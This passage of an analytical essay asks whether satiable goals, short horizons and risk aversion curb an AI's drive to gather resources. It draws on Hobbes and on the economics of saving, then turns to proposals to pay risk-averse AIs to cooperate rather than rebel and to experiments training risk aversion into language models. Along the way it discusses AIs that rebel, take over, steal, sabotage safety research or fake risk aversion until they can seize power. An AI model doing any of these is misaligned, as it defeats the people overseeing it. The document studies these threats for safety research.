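A gang of thieves may recruit more members when the keeper strengthens the defenses, whereas a comet doesn't get bigger when the keeper builds a thicker roof. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes used the danger from other people to explain why even modest people seek power. In chapter 11, he ascribes to everyone a desire for "power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He argues that people may seek more power even if they don't hope for greater pleasure and could be content with moderate power, because they cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have "without the acquisition of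 more".

Only some of Hobbes's people have bounded goals. In the same chapter, he denies that human desire ever comes to rest, and says that kings who have made themselves secure go on to want fame or pleasure. He separates the motives more carefully in the thirteenth chapter. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but could not survive for long by only defending themselves. Hobbes calls their motive "diffidence", meaning distrust, and distinguishes it from competition for gain and the pursuit of glory. He thinks the reasonable response to distrust is to overpower others first, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.

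Rivals can give an agent with a short horizon the incentives of one with a long horizon. If thieves have a 10% chance of taking the painting each year, the painting has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% raises that chance by 56 points, slightly more than the thousand-year keeper gained in a safer world. The incentive to reduce risk depends roughly on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years.

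Two satiable agents can also acquire far more as rivals than either would alone, because their defences can cancel out. Suppose two keepers, each with one painting, distrust each other, and each one's chance of keeping its own painting equals its share of the guards the two employ. A guard costs each keeper 0.01, on a scale where keeping the painting is worth 1. If each keeper does the best it can given what the other does, both end up with 25 guards and a 50% chance of success, the same chance they would have had with one guard each. If the price of a guard fell tenfold, each would employ 250. In the exponential model, the same fall in price added only about 23 units for the agent that was merely checking its work.

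Hobbes's solution is for people to give up their claim to everything on condition that others do the same, under a common power that keeps them all in awe. The example of the two keepers shows why people might need that power. Both keepers would be better off with one guard each, since their chances of success would stay the same and each would save 0.24. But if one kept to a single guard, the other would do best with nine, which would give it a 90% chance of success.

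Hobbes assumes that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or allying with others. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have less to fear from people, but it could also overpower them at less risk, and it might worry that they would build a rival. Even so, this motive has a limit, unlike the paperclip maker's. Once no one can endanger the agent, more power doesn't make it safer from rivals, unless it cares enough about the distant future to prepare for aliens.

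### The four cases

According to *Superintelligence 12*, short horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should each make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. The arithmetic supports this, but either one alone doesn't always remove the incentive to invest.

| Case | Incentive to gather resources | Strength | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a carton of milk within ten minutes | Present until the deadline, absent afterwards | Very weak once success is likely | Doubt about whether the milk has arrived |
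| Keep one painting intact for a thousand years | Present throughout | Strong while the painting is in danger, weak once it is well protected, and strong again if rivals keep arming | Risks that add up over the years |
| Make as many paperclips as possible in the next hour | Present while resources can still pay off within the hour | Strong if the agent can acquire and use resources within minutes, otherwise weak | Every further paperclip counts |
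| Make as many paperclips as possible, ever | Present throughout | Strongest, with no amount at which the agent has enough | Every further paperclip counts, and there is time for slow investments to pay off |

Either a long horizon or an unbounded goal can be enough to create a strong incentive to acquire resources. The horizon explanation therefore wrongly predicts that the one-hour paperclip maker will leave resources alone, and the unbounded-goal explanation wrongly predicts the same of the painting's keeper. If the owner supplies a good vault and the law deters thieves, the keeper has very little to gain by acquiring more, however patient it is. Nothing an owner could supply would leave so little to gain for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

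## What economic theory says about patience, satiation and saving

Economists have long studied a milder version of the painting keeper's problem, in which a household gives up something now for resources it can use later. In a model of saving, an economist can change how patient the household is without changing what it wants, or the reverse. This makes such models a good way to test the horizon and unbounded-goal explanations, at least for agents that get resources by earning and saving them.

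### Ramsey's patient saver

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, traces the modern theory of economic growth and much of the theory of household saving to this article. Ramsey's saver lives forever, and its savings are never destroyed. It is also perfectly patient, with a discount factor of 1, because Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less than earlier enjoyment.

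Over an endless future, many different plans give an infinite total of enjoyment, so Ramsey instead added up how far enjoyment falls short of "Bliss" at each moment. Bliss is the highest rate of enjoyment that the saver could ever reach or approach. The best plan makes the total shortfall as small as possible. A plan that settles anywhere below Bliss has an infinite shortfall, so the saver must head for Bliss and can choose only how fast to approach it.

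Leaving out the choice of how much to work, let c be what the saver consumes in a year, U(c) the enjoyment this brings, u(c) the extra enjoyment from one more pound (its marginal utility), and s the amount saved. Ramsey's rule is

$$s \times u(c) = B - U(c).$$

In words, saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money should equal the amount by which present enjoyment falls short of Bliss. Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a short explanation. Spending one more pound this year gains the saver u(c), but it also delays every later stage of the approach to Bliss by 1/s of a year, which loses the saver (B − U(c))/s. On the best plan, the gain and the loss are equal.

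The rule requires a lot of saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year spends £200 and saves £300. Its enjoyment is 3 on a scale where Bliss is 8, and an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of enjoyment, so both sides of the equation equal 5 (300 × 1/60 and 8 − 3).

To see what happens near Bliss, suppose the saver's wants are satiable. It can use at most b a year, and its enjoyment is

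$$U(c) = B - \tfrac{1}{2}(b-c)^2.$$

Marginal utility is then b − c, and the rule gives s = (b − c)/2. Since consumption is income minus saving, the saver saves the difference between b and its income. If b is 100, a saver with an income of 80 saves 20, one with an income of 95 saves 5, and one with an income of 100 saves nothing. Extra capital wouldn't harm this last saver, but it has no reason to want any, so it stops accumulating despite its infinite horizon and perfect patience.

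The result is different if utility has a ceiling that the saver can never reach. Take U(c) = 1 − e<sup>−αc</sup>, the function that Forethought applies to an AI's wealth. Bliss is 1, the shortfall is e<sup>−αc</sup> and marginal utility is αe<sup>−αc</sup>, so the rule gives

$$s = \frac{e^{-\alpha c}}{\alpha e^{-\alpha c}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With α at 0.01, the saver puts away 100 every year, however rich it becomes. Both savers are equally patient and have bounded utility, but only the satiable one ever stops saving.

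### Patient compared with whom?

Ramsey also considered savers who discount the future. A discount rate of δ corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + δ), so a rate of 4% means a factor of about 0.96. If a saver's discount rate is below the interest rate, its consumption rises until it reaches Bliss. If the discount rate is above the interest rate, the saver spends its capital and borrows what it can, and its consumption falls towards bare subsistence. Someone with a discount rate of 3% therefore saves when the interest rate is 4% and borrows when it is 2%.

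The interest rate depends on how much everyone saves, and this affects who ends up owning capital. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) studied an economy whose households differ in patience and cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital.

Suppose three households have discount rates of 3%, 4% and 5%. At an interest rate of 4%, the first would keep saving, and its extra capital would push the interest rate down until it settled at 3%. At that rate the other two would prefer to spend now, so they would run down their capital and live on their wages. Even a household with a discount rate of 3.01% would end up with no capital. If the first household left, the second would eventually own all the capital, although its patience and wants had not changed.

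How much an agent accumulates can depend on how patient it is relative to the agents around it. Becker's result describes a state where such an economy can settle, though it may take a very long time to get there or never do so. The result also assumes that the most patient household always has a use for more. At the end of the 1928 article, Ramsey considered families who can all reach Bliss on a finite income. Every family with a discount rate below the interest rate gets there and stops accumulating, which leaves room for others to do the same. Satiation therefore prevents one owner from ending up with everything, but the remaining, less patient families still fall to subsistence because they keep choosing to spend early.

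### Saving against bad luck

Ramsey thought the most serious omission from the theory was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. Later economists added a milder kind of uncertainty, in which income is uncertain but savings are safe. Precautionary saving is how much more an agent saves when its future income is uncertain than it would if it were sure of receiving the average income.

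An agent that dislikes risk has a reason to save more when facing it only if the risk makes an extra dollar next year more valuable on average. Suppose the agent's consumption next year will be either 900 or 1,100, with equal probability, instead of 1,000 for certain. With the exponential utility function above and α at 0.01, an extra dollar is worth 2.72 times as much at 900 as at 1,000, and 0.37 times as much at 1,100. The average is 1.54, so the risk makes an extra dollar 54% more valuable. With the quadratic function, marginal utility falls in a straight line as consumption rises, so the dollar's higher value at 900 is exactly offset by its lower value at 1,100, and the agent has no reason to save more even though it dislikes the risk.

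The exponential agent differs because its marginal utility is convex, falling steeply at first and then leveling off. In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball called the strength of the precautionary saving motive "prudence" and measured it by −u‴/u″, where the primes mark the second and third derivatives of the utility function. Prudence is α at every level of consumption for the exponential function and zero for the quadratic one.

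### How fast a prudent saver accumulates

Caballero (1990), in *Consumption Puzzles and Precautionary Savings*, worked out what the exponential agent does over an endless future. On the best plan, the agent can't gain by moving a dollar from this period to the next. If it saves a dollar, interest increases it and discounting reduces the value of the result. When the interest rate equals the discount rate, these cancel out, and marginal utility today must equal expected marginal utility tomorrow:

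$$\alpha e^{-\alpha c_t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha e^{-\alpha c_{t+1}}\big].$$

Suppose consumption changes each period by a steady amount Γ plus a random shock v, which has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Substituting c<sub>t+1</sub> = c<sub>t</sub> + Γ + v and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

$$1 = e^{-\alpha\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha v}\big] = e^{-\alpha\Gamma}\,e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2/2}, \quad\text{so}\quad \Gamma = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}.$$

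With α at 0.01 and σ at 100, expected consumption rises by 50 every period. The agent funds this increase from interest, so at a rate of 4% it must add 1,250 to its wealth each period to spend another 50 in the next. Its wealth therefore grows without limit, even though its utility can never exceed 1. Without uncertainty it would save nothing, because its discount rate equals the interest rate.

The size of this effect depends heavily on how long income shocks last. The σ in the formula is the shock to consumption, which equals the shock to income only if that shock is permanent. If a bad year has no effect on later income, the agent can spread the loss over the rest of its life. At 4% interest, an income shock of 100 then changes its consumption by less than 4 a period, and Γ falls from 50 to about 0.07.

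Impatience can cancel the effect, but if the shocks are large, the agent may have to be very impatient. With permanent shocks of 100, its discount factor would have to fall from 0.96 to about 0.58 before its consumption stopped rising, whereas with shocks of 10 a fall to about 0.955 would be enough.

A finite life limits accumulation more reliably. As Caballero showed in *Earnings Uncertainty and Aggregate Wealth Accumulation* (1991), an agent that lives for T periods, with interest and discount rates of zero, holds wealth at age t of

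$$\frac{\Gamma\,t\,(T-t)}{2}.$$

The agent's wealth rises until the middle of its life and then falls to zero. If Γ is 50, wealth peaks at 15,625 for a life of 50 periods and at 62,500 for a life of 100. Doubling the horizon quadruples peak wealth, although the agent's attitude to risk is the same. This is good evidence for the horizon explanation, because the agent does not discount within its life and its utility is bounded.

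Caballero also used figures meant to resemble American households, with income uncertainty of 10% a year and working lives of 50 years. Precaution alone produced average wealth of about three years' consumption, compared with 5.2 years' in the United States at the time. The result shows how strong the motive could be, but not how much of people's wealth it explains. The exponential function also permits negative consumption, which Caballero acknowledges as a flaw. In the example above, an agent with an income of 1,000 and no wealth would have to consume −250 to save its 1,250.

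### Satiable wants under uncertainty

With the quadratic function, the same reasoning gives no upward drift. Marginal utility is b − c, so setting its value today equal to its expected value tomorrow gives

$$b - c_t = \mathbb{E}[\,b - c_{t+1}], \quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}[c_{t+1}] = c_t.$$

This is the result of Hall (1978), in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis*, that consumption tomorrow is on average the same as consumption today. The derivation in Econ-ARK's teaching notes, *The Random Walk Model of Consumption*, assumes that the consumer is too poor ever to reach b, so it doesn't prove that a satiable agent doesn't save for safety. Above b, the quadratic function implies that more consumption makes the agent worse off, a property that Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, calls unattractive.

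A real agent with more than it can use could leave the rest alone. If it can discard a surplus freely, an extra dollar above b is worth nothing instead of less than nothing, and marginal utility becomes

$$\max(0,\; b-c).$$

This line slopes down to zero at b and then stays flat. The bend makes it convex, so the precautionary motive returns.

Suppose b is 100 and the agent has one more period to provide for, when its resources are equally likely to be 10 above or 10 below plan. If it consumes 95 now, an extra dollar today is worth 5. If it also plans to consume 95 next period, it will have either 85 or 105, where an extra dollar is worth 15 or nothing, or 7.5 on average. The agent therefore saves until an extra dollar today is worth as much as an extra dollar next period is worth on average.

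| Consumption now | Average resources planned for next period | Extra set aside for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 99 | 108 | 9 |
| 100 | At least 110 | At least 10 |

Far below satiation, the agent behaves like Hall's. As it nears satiation, it saves more, because a dollar now is worth little to it, while a dollar after a bad shock would still be worth a lot. This is another form of the reply from certainty, since an agent whose wants are nearly met gives up little by making sure they stay met.

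The agent may still want only a limited amount of wealth. Suppose it needs 100 a period indefinitely, the interest rate is 4% and its income is a steady 90. With wealth of 250, interest covers the missing 10, and it has no use for more. If its income instead varies between 40 and 140, with the same average, it could use wealth of up to 1,500, since the interest would cover the missing 60 even if every period were the worst possible. Uncertainty makes the most it could want six times larger, but still finite. But if income has no lower limit, or if a disaster such as Ramsey's earthquakes can destroy the savings themselves, no amount of wealth is certain to be enough.

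### Impatient savers with a target

Most people don't save without limit, and economists have an explanation that doesn't involve satiation. Carroll's *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997) describes households that face serious income risk and are impatient enough that they would spend more than they earn if their income were certain. Such a household's wealth moves towards a target. When its wealth is below the target, it saves because its fear of a bad year outweighs its impatience, and when its wealth is above the target, its impatience is stronger and it spends the excess.

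The household in the 2001 article has the utility function −1/c, which rises towards zero without reaching it, so more consumption always raises its utility. It has a target because its prudence, 3/c, falls as its consumption rises. The exponential agent's prudence is constant, so making that agent more impatient lowers Γ by the same amount whether it is rich or poor, and doesn't create a target.

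These households are impatient only in a special sense. In Carroll's example, the household has a discount factor of 0.96, the interest rate is 4% and income grows by 3% a year. Without risk, it would want almost level consumption throughout its life, which would mean borrowing now against higher earnings later. The condition for a target is

$$(R\beta)^{1/\rho} < G,$$

where R is 1 plus the interest rate, β the discount factor, ρ a measure of risk aversion and G the growth factor of income. Here the left side is 0.999 and the right side 1.03. If income stopped growing and the discount factor rose from 0.96 to 0.962, the condition would fail. A difference in patience too small to notice in daily life can thus separate a household with a target from one without.

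Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, distinguish several such conditions and recommend that economists always add an adjective to "patience" to specify which kind they mean. They also show that permanent income shocks tighten the condition for an individual target to exist. The target is a ratio of wealth to income, so wealth still grows with income, doubling about every 23 years if income grows 3% a year.

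### Which results apply to other agents

Ramsey's comparison between an agent's discount rate and the return on its resources should apply widely. As in the earlier investment example, even a very impatient agent has reason to invest if its resources grow fast enough and it has a use for more. The distinction between a ceiling on utility and a point of satiation should also apply to any agent that maximises expected utility, because it depends on the shape of the utility function and not on anything specific to households.

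Endless accumulation is harder to generalize because it depends on a fixed interest rate, which is a reasonable assumption for one small saver but not for a whole economy. If everyone saved like the exponential agent, the return would fall below their discount rate until they stopped accumulating. Caballero puts the gap between the two rates at about six percentage points, assuming risk aversion typical of American households. An agent large enough to affect the return on its own investments would face the same limit.

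The models also assume that savings soften bad luck, such as a loss of income, but don't make it less likely. The painting's keeper, however, can buy a better lock, and in the earlier stopping-point model each unit of resources reduced the remaining danger. An agent that can reduce its risks may need far less wealth than one that can only save against them.

Finally, a household in these models can gain resources only by consuming less, never by taking them from others. It ultimately wants to consume, so saving means giving up something it values. The keeper of a painting doesn't want to consume anything, so it loses nothing it values by spending less on itself. Impatience would lead a buffer-stock household to run down its resources, but it gives the keeper no reason to do so unless holding them interferes with protecting the painting.

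## Risk aversion in resources: when a modest agent prefers a small sure payment

Unlike the households in these models, an AI might be able to seize resources, but people might catch it and leave it with nothing. Whether it tries depends partly on whether it is risk-averse in resources. A risk-averse AI values each additional unit less than the one before, so it prefers a sure modest amount to a gamble on a vast one.

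### A sure reward or a chance at the universe

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a conference talk from after 2008 on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines an AI confined to a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. If shutdown has a utility of 0 and taking over the universe has a utility of 1, the AI cooperates when the reward is worth more than 0.8 to it, even though it would prefer the universe.

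Salamon considers AIs that value having up to n copies of some genome, and asks whether they would take a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. If n is small, the AI takes the trillionth, because it has room for n copies and the rest of the universe is worth nothing to the AI. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI gambles, because the gamble gives it 100 billion times as many copies on average. Both goals are bounded, so a bound makes an agent cautious only if a small share of the resources at stake is enough to get close to it.

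The result is less obvious when n is far larger than the universe could hold. Suppose there is a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance that physics permits something like a wormhole to enough resources for 10<sup>200</sup> copies. On average, that possibility is worth 10<sup>180</sup> copies, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the AI would spend everything it had on physics experiments. Salamon thinks this could make it fairly risk-averse, because doubling its resources wouldn't double its chance of a discovery. If a trillionth of the universe gave it a fifth of the chance that the whole universe would, it would prefer a sure trillionth to a 10% chance of getting the whole universe. The one-fifth figure is invented, though, and nobody knows how the chance of such a discovery depends on resources.

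Many people seem to have preferences like these. Salamon mentions that most people would apparently choose a guaranteed happy life in the United States over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10<sup>100</sup> years. If both people and AIs would rather have a sure share than flip a coin for everything, they can gain by agreeing to split. Salamon therefore recommends research on "resource-satiable" AI designs, which have goals that modest resources would largely fulfil.

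### The price of cooperation

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill wrote in June 2026, gives figures for such a deal. Developers would pay their risk-averse AIs for their work. Instead of rebelling, an AI with goals that its developers didn't intend could spend the money on those goals, subject to some vetting.

The running example is an AI with the utility function 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>, where w is its savings in dollars plus the present value of its future pay. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it an arbitrarily large fortune and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance people will pay the x dollars they promised and a 49% chance they will pay nothing.

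No fortune is worth more than 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The AI therefore cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad x > 100\ln 51 \approx 393.2.$$

A sure payment of $394 is enough for the modest agent to give up its chance at a fortune, however large the fortune is. A risk-neutral AI, which values every dollar equally, would need an offer of 98% of the universe at the same odds.

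More generally, let p be the chance of payment if the AI cooperates, q the chance of success if it rebels, and α the number that sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. The offer then has to be more than

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{p-q}\right).$$

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Offer needed if α = 0.01 | Offer needed if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.94 million |
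| 90% | 50% | $82 | $811,000 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | $2.4 million |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.6 million |
| 99% | 99% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The AI in the last column is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums, being roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. Yet it still prefers some finite sum for certain to a 50% chance of getting the universe, so developers wouldn't need to set α to an exact value.

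If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought calculates that for an AI producing 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, this wage is about 0.1% of what leading AI companies charged for their best models' output in 2026. The $3.94 million offer is worth about $1,000 a day.

A more patient AI would accept a smaller payment. One that discounted the future at 1% a year would need only about a cent a day, while one that discounted it at 100% a year would need more than a dollar a day, because the patient AI would give more weight to the future wages it stood to lose. A long horizon can therefore make an agent easier to restrain, if its utility has a low ceiling and it trusts people to keep paying for decades.

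This AI always wants more money, so it would take another dollar whenever doing so had no risk or other disadvantage. But once it has $394, its utility is about 0.98, so it would stake all its savings on a bid for the universe only if the bid had more than a 98% chance of success. The ceiling on its utility affects which gambles it accepts much more than whether it wants more resources.

Developers who make an AI too risk-averse could encourage it to commit small thefts. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If α, its degree of risk aversion, is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09, so it cooperates. If α is 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing about 0.63, so it steals.

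### When no payment is enough

A deal is possible only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. If a rebellion has a 99.9% chance of success and people have a 99% chance of keeping their promise, even offering the AI the whole universe wouldn't be enough. Salamon describes the same limit. Deals matter for AIs of intermediate strength, because an AI much weaker than people isn't a threat and one that is nearly sure to win has no reason to trade.

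Forethought hopes to use that middle period, when an AI is not yet powerful enough to be sure of winning and has to consider that an apparent chance to escape may be a test. People could pay AIs at this stage to reveal any unintended goals and to help with the research needed to make later systems safe. The plan is reasonable if the middle period lasts long enough for the research to succeed, but it gives no protection from later systems if the research fails.

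Small offers can help an AI trust that people will pay. People can build a track record by quickly and repeatedly paying a few hundred dollars, which they could not do with promises of half the universe. But developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it has reason to doubt that record. Many tests of AI systems also involve fake offers, which could make real ones less convincing.

Outsiders could try to buy the same AI's cooperation. A larger offer alone wouldn't work, because an AI with a 51% chance of $394 from its developers would refuse a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. But an outsider who seemed more reliable than the developers could hire it for very little.

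### A ceiling without a floor

The function 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup> has a ceiling of 1 but no floor, so bad outcomes can matter far more to the AI than good ones. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, where w is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would rather have no paperclips than accept a one-in-100-million chance of that world, even if it would otherwise get as many blue paperclips as it liked.

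This seems to give the AI a strong reason to take over, since control would let it prevent such catastrophes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful takeover would eliminate that risk. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, rebelling cuts the risk to 10%, while cooperating leaves it at 20%.

Forethought replies that the AI could spend its pay to make the catastrophe less bad. If a dollar buys one blue paperclip, $394 makes the outcome about 51 times less bad, because the exponential function makes the first few improvements extremely valuable. With a 51% chance of payment, cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe in which the AI has no money to make it less bad. That is slightly lower than the 10% chance after rebelling, and the AI still cooperates for $394.

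The reply works only if the money is still useful in a catastrophe. Suppose the AI's chance of receiving and spending it falls to 40% in that case, perhaps because the company has collapsed. Cooperating then leaves a 12% chance of a catastrophe that the money does nothing to soften, and no sum is large enough to make up the difference. In the most worrying catastrophes, there might well be nobody left to pay the AI or sell it anything.

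Because of the missing floor, such an AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, if it cared only about human welfare. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within constraints.

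A related objection is that a risk-averse AI might take over the world to make the future more predictable. Even a small purchase can change who meets whom and which people are born, with large effects on how many paperclips exist centuries later. An AI in control of the world could remove most of that uncertainty.

How unpredictable the future is matters very little in Forethought's model, because the AI faces the same uncertainty if it rebels and fails. If a successful rebellion would bring 1,000 paperclips, the AI needs a payment worth 392.95 paperclips to cooperate when the future is predictable, and at most 393.18 however unpredictable it becomes.

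The model assumes that the future is equally unpredictable after cooperation and after a failed rebellion. Let M be the average of e<sup>−0.01Y</sup>, where Y is the unpredictable change in the number of paperclips, so that a higher M means a more threatening future. If the AI has a 51% chance of being paid for cooperating and a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, no payment works if M is more than about 2% higher after cooperation than after a failed rebellion. If the AI were 99% sure of payment, M could be almost 50 times higher after cooperation before no payment would work. Making payment more reliable therefore protects against this problem much better than raising the salary.

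### Paying an AI with what it already wants

In March 2026, Alex Mallen wrote Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so is cheap. Developers would have to find out what the AI already wants and how much of it is enough, but they wouldn't have to change its attitude to risk.

To measure how much an AI values a sure outcome, developers would offer it a choice between that outcome and a 99% chance of the inexpensive thing it most wants. If the AI is indifferent, the sure outcome gives it 99% of the value of that thing. If it is also 95% confident that developers will keep their word, an AI with only such inexpensive wants would rebel only if its chance of success were above about 94%.

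Getting honest answers may be the hardest part. When Mallen tried a version of the choice on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind. The denial may have been accurate, or the model may have learned that developers don't want it to have such preferences. The method also works only for wants that developers can satisfy separately in each task. For example, developers can't run repeated honest trials with an AI that wants them to store it permanently, because they will either store it or not.

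Satisfying these wants can also leave an AI with only its ambitious motives to act on. Mallen compares this to a government that feeds people who are opposed to it, which gives them more time and energy to organise a rebellion. Even if such an AI didn't try to take power because it feared losing what it had been given, it might sabotage safety research if it thought nobody would notice. Redwood Research accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy the AI's wants. To rule out this risk, developers would have to show that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding a few that are.

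The proposal seems most useful for an AI that mostly wants to help, can't yet overpower its developers, and does careless safety research because it is too concerned with getting a high score. Giving it the score in advance might let it concentrate on the research. But the AI might also become lazy, and training it to work hard again could bring back a desire that is harder to satisfy.

Forethought gives a reason for paying an AI in money or computing power instead of scores. An AI could be risk-averse about its score but risk-neutral about paperclips, and would then risk any score for a chance to fill the universe with them. But money can buy paperclips, along with most other things. An AI that knows this can't consistently be risk-averse about money and risk-neutral about paperclips, at least if each extra dollar buys as many paperclips as the last. Forethought conjectures that training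 an AI to be risk-averse about money would therefore also shape how it values its final goals.

### Teaching risk aversion with small gambles

Developers can't offer an AI a real chance to take over the world and then correct it if it accepts, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it treats large ones the same way.

Forethought suggests using real money. In one method, an AI might choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and spend what it wins. Another method changes ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for good performance. Developers would pay the AI just enough for each reward to raise its utility by a fixed amount. If a unit of reward should raise utility by 0.1, then with α at 0.01 the first unit earns $10.54 and the ninth $69.31, because the AI is richer by then and values each dollar less. Ignoring discounting,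 the AI's final utility is

$$u(\text{final wealth}) = u(\text{initial wealth}) + 0.1 \times \text{total reward}.$$

The plan with the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest expected utility, so training would favour the right choices. But an AI that cared only about the reward would make the same choices, and so would an ambitious AI that was pretending to be risk-averse until it had a real chance of taking over. Forethought hopes to teach risk aversion before an AI can pretend in this way, and cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to get the language model GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices.

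Ordinary safety training may already make models slightly more risk-averse. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty had this effect. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

Such models may still take risks for enormous prizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They taught it to make risk-averse choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. One option, representing cooperation, gave a better chance of a smaller prize, while another, representing rebellion, gave a worse chance of a far larger one.

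| Method | How often the model cooperated at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No extra training | About 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on worked answers) | About 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning that includes questions with tied options | About 70% |

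The effect at least partly carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other small models. This is encouraging, because a model could easily have learned a rule that applied only to sums like those it was trained on. But a model that cooperates 70% of the time is a poor safeguard. If it made ten such choices independently, it would cooperate in all of them less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

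*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried describing a risk-averse character instead of training the model on gambles. (Thornley is a coauthor of both experiments.) The researchers wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements about the model's attitude to risk, including the formula with α at 0.01. One copy of a model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. A second copy, without those instructions, answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and training moved its answers towards the teacher's. None of the training questions used the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

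All four models behaved cautiously when the constitution was in their instructions. After training, Google's two Gemma models kept nearly all of that caution without the instructions, but the two Qwen models kept much less of it on the standard test.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the test, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely" or asking the model to act through a software tool. On four such tests, the best character-trained version of each Qwen model averaged 90% and 95% right choices, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The Qwen figures are for the best of twelve versions, so they probably overstate what a developer could expect from a single attempt.

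Some of the models trained on gambles had learned little beyond the format. When they had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, they often put all of it into the gamble. After character training, by contrast, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time on a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution, and it answered without calculating.

These experiments can't separate risk aversion from satiation, because the constitution also taught the model to say "I am content with enough", which is never true of an agent with the exponential utility function. Still, the models' answers to questions about seeking wealth barely changed, while their stated attitudes to risk changed a good deal where the training worked. This fits the distinction between wanting more and taking risks to get it, but the evidence is weak because it comes from questionnaires and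 from models far less capable than the best of 2026.

### Risk aversion can look like impatience

Another way to stop an AI from planning an escape would be to make it myopic. Salamon describes an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans anything that takes longer. This is hard to do safely because such an AI may tamper with its clock, as an agent with a deadline might. If it has a more robust idea of time, it may try to invent a time machine to return to the moment it values most.

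Dhoot and colleagues found that training for risk aversion may accidentally produce some myopia. All four of their models preferred immediate rewards more strongly after character training, and this was the largest consistent side effect. Forethought had warned that such training could bring out a wider personality, such as a timid or easily satisfied one.

A risk-averse agent can also look impatient even if its discount rate hasn't changed. Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 and a discount rate of 10% a year can have $400 today or $4,000 in a year. The $400 gives it a utility of 0.98, so it waits only if it is more than 98% sure of getting the larger sum. A risk-neutral AI with the same discount rate would wait if it were more than 11% sure. We can't tell from the questionnaires which explanation is right for these models. Researchers could test this by offering delayed rewards that the model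 regarded as certain and varying only the delay. The painting's owner would need a test like that before trusting a caretaker trained to be modest, because one that had also become impatient might neglect the risks of the next century.

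## What AI agents do when their tasks are bounded

Developers can't inspect an AI's utility function, but they can give the AI a task with a clear stopping point and see whether it stops. Several research groups have done this with language model agents that run commands, spend budgets or look after a simulated body.

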